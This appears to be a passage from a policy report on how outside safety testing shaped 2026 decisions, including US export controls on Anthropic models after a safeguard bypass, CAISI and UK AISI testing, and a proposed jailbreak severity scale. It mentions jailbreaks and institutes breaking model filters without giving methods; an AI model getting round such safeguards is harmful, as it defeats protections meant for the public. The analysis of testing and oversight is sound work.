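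The claim that the bypass prompted the order is well supported, since the government's and the company's accounts agree on it. It is less certain that CAISI's verdict led the government to lift the controls. The public learned of that verdict through Anthropic, and an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Executive Order 14409 had given agencies until 2 July to take urgent steps to protect those systems. The controls ended two days before that deadline, so the government might have lifted them then whatever CAISI had found.

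The value of the restriction also depended on what attackers could get elsewhere. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) notes that Chinese open-source models were starting to show hacking abilities similar to those of the leading American models. The head of one security company complained that the controls restricted only organisations that needed to test their own systems.

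Officials and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. It is developing the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A shared scale would have clarified the June dispute but not resolved it, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about the facts. Anthropic would have scored the bypass low on the first two criteria, and the government would have scored it high.

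### Where influence is harder to establish

The release of GPT-5.6 shows how a voluntary scheme can affect a launch without any published finding. On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. In early July the administration approved a broad launch. The government may have acted on test results, but it has not said which ones or what would have led it to refuse.

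The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The argument is plausible, though OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. The think tank does not object to the government having such a power, but wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal days before the Commerce Department's letter. According to Rozenshtein, he wanted the government to be able to block a model that third-party assessment had found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

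Outside tests probably influence developers more often than they influence governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that both institutes tested several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and that their findings helped the company strengthen its protections. Similarly, OpenAI changed its safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 after UK AISI had broken them. In each case the developer could fix the problem without abandoning the release. Published cases in which a developer cancelled a release because of an outsider's result are much harder to find.

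According to Edwards, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Most of the results are not public, so nobody outside the government and the companies can count how many evaluations changed a decision.
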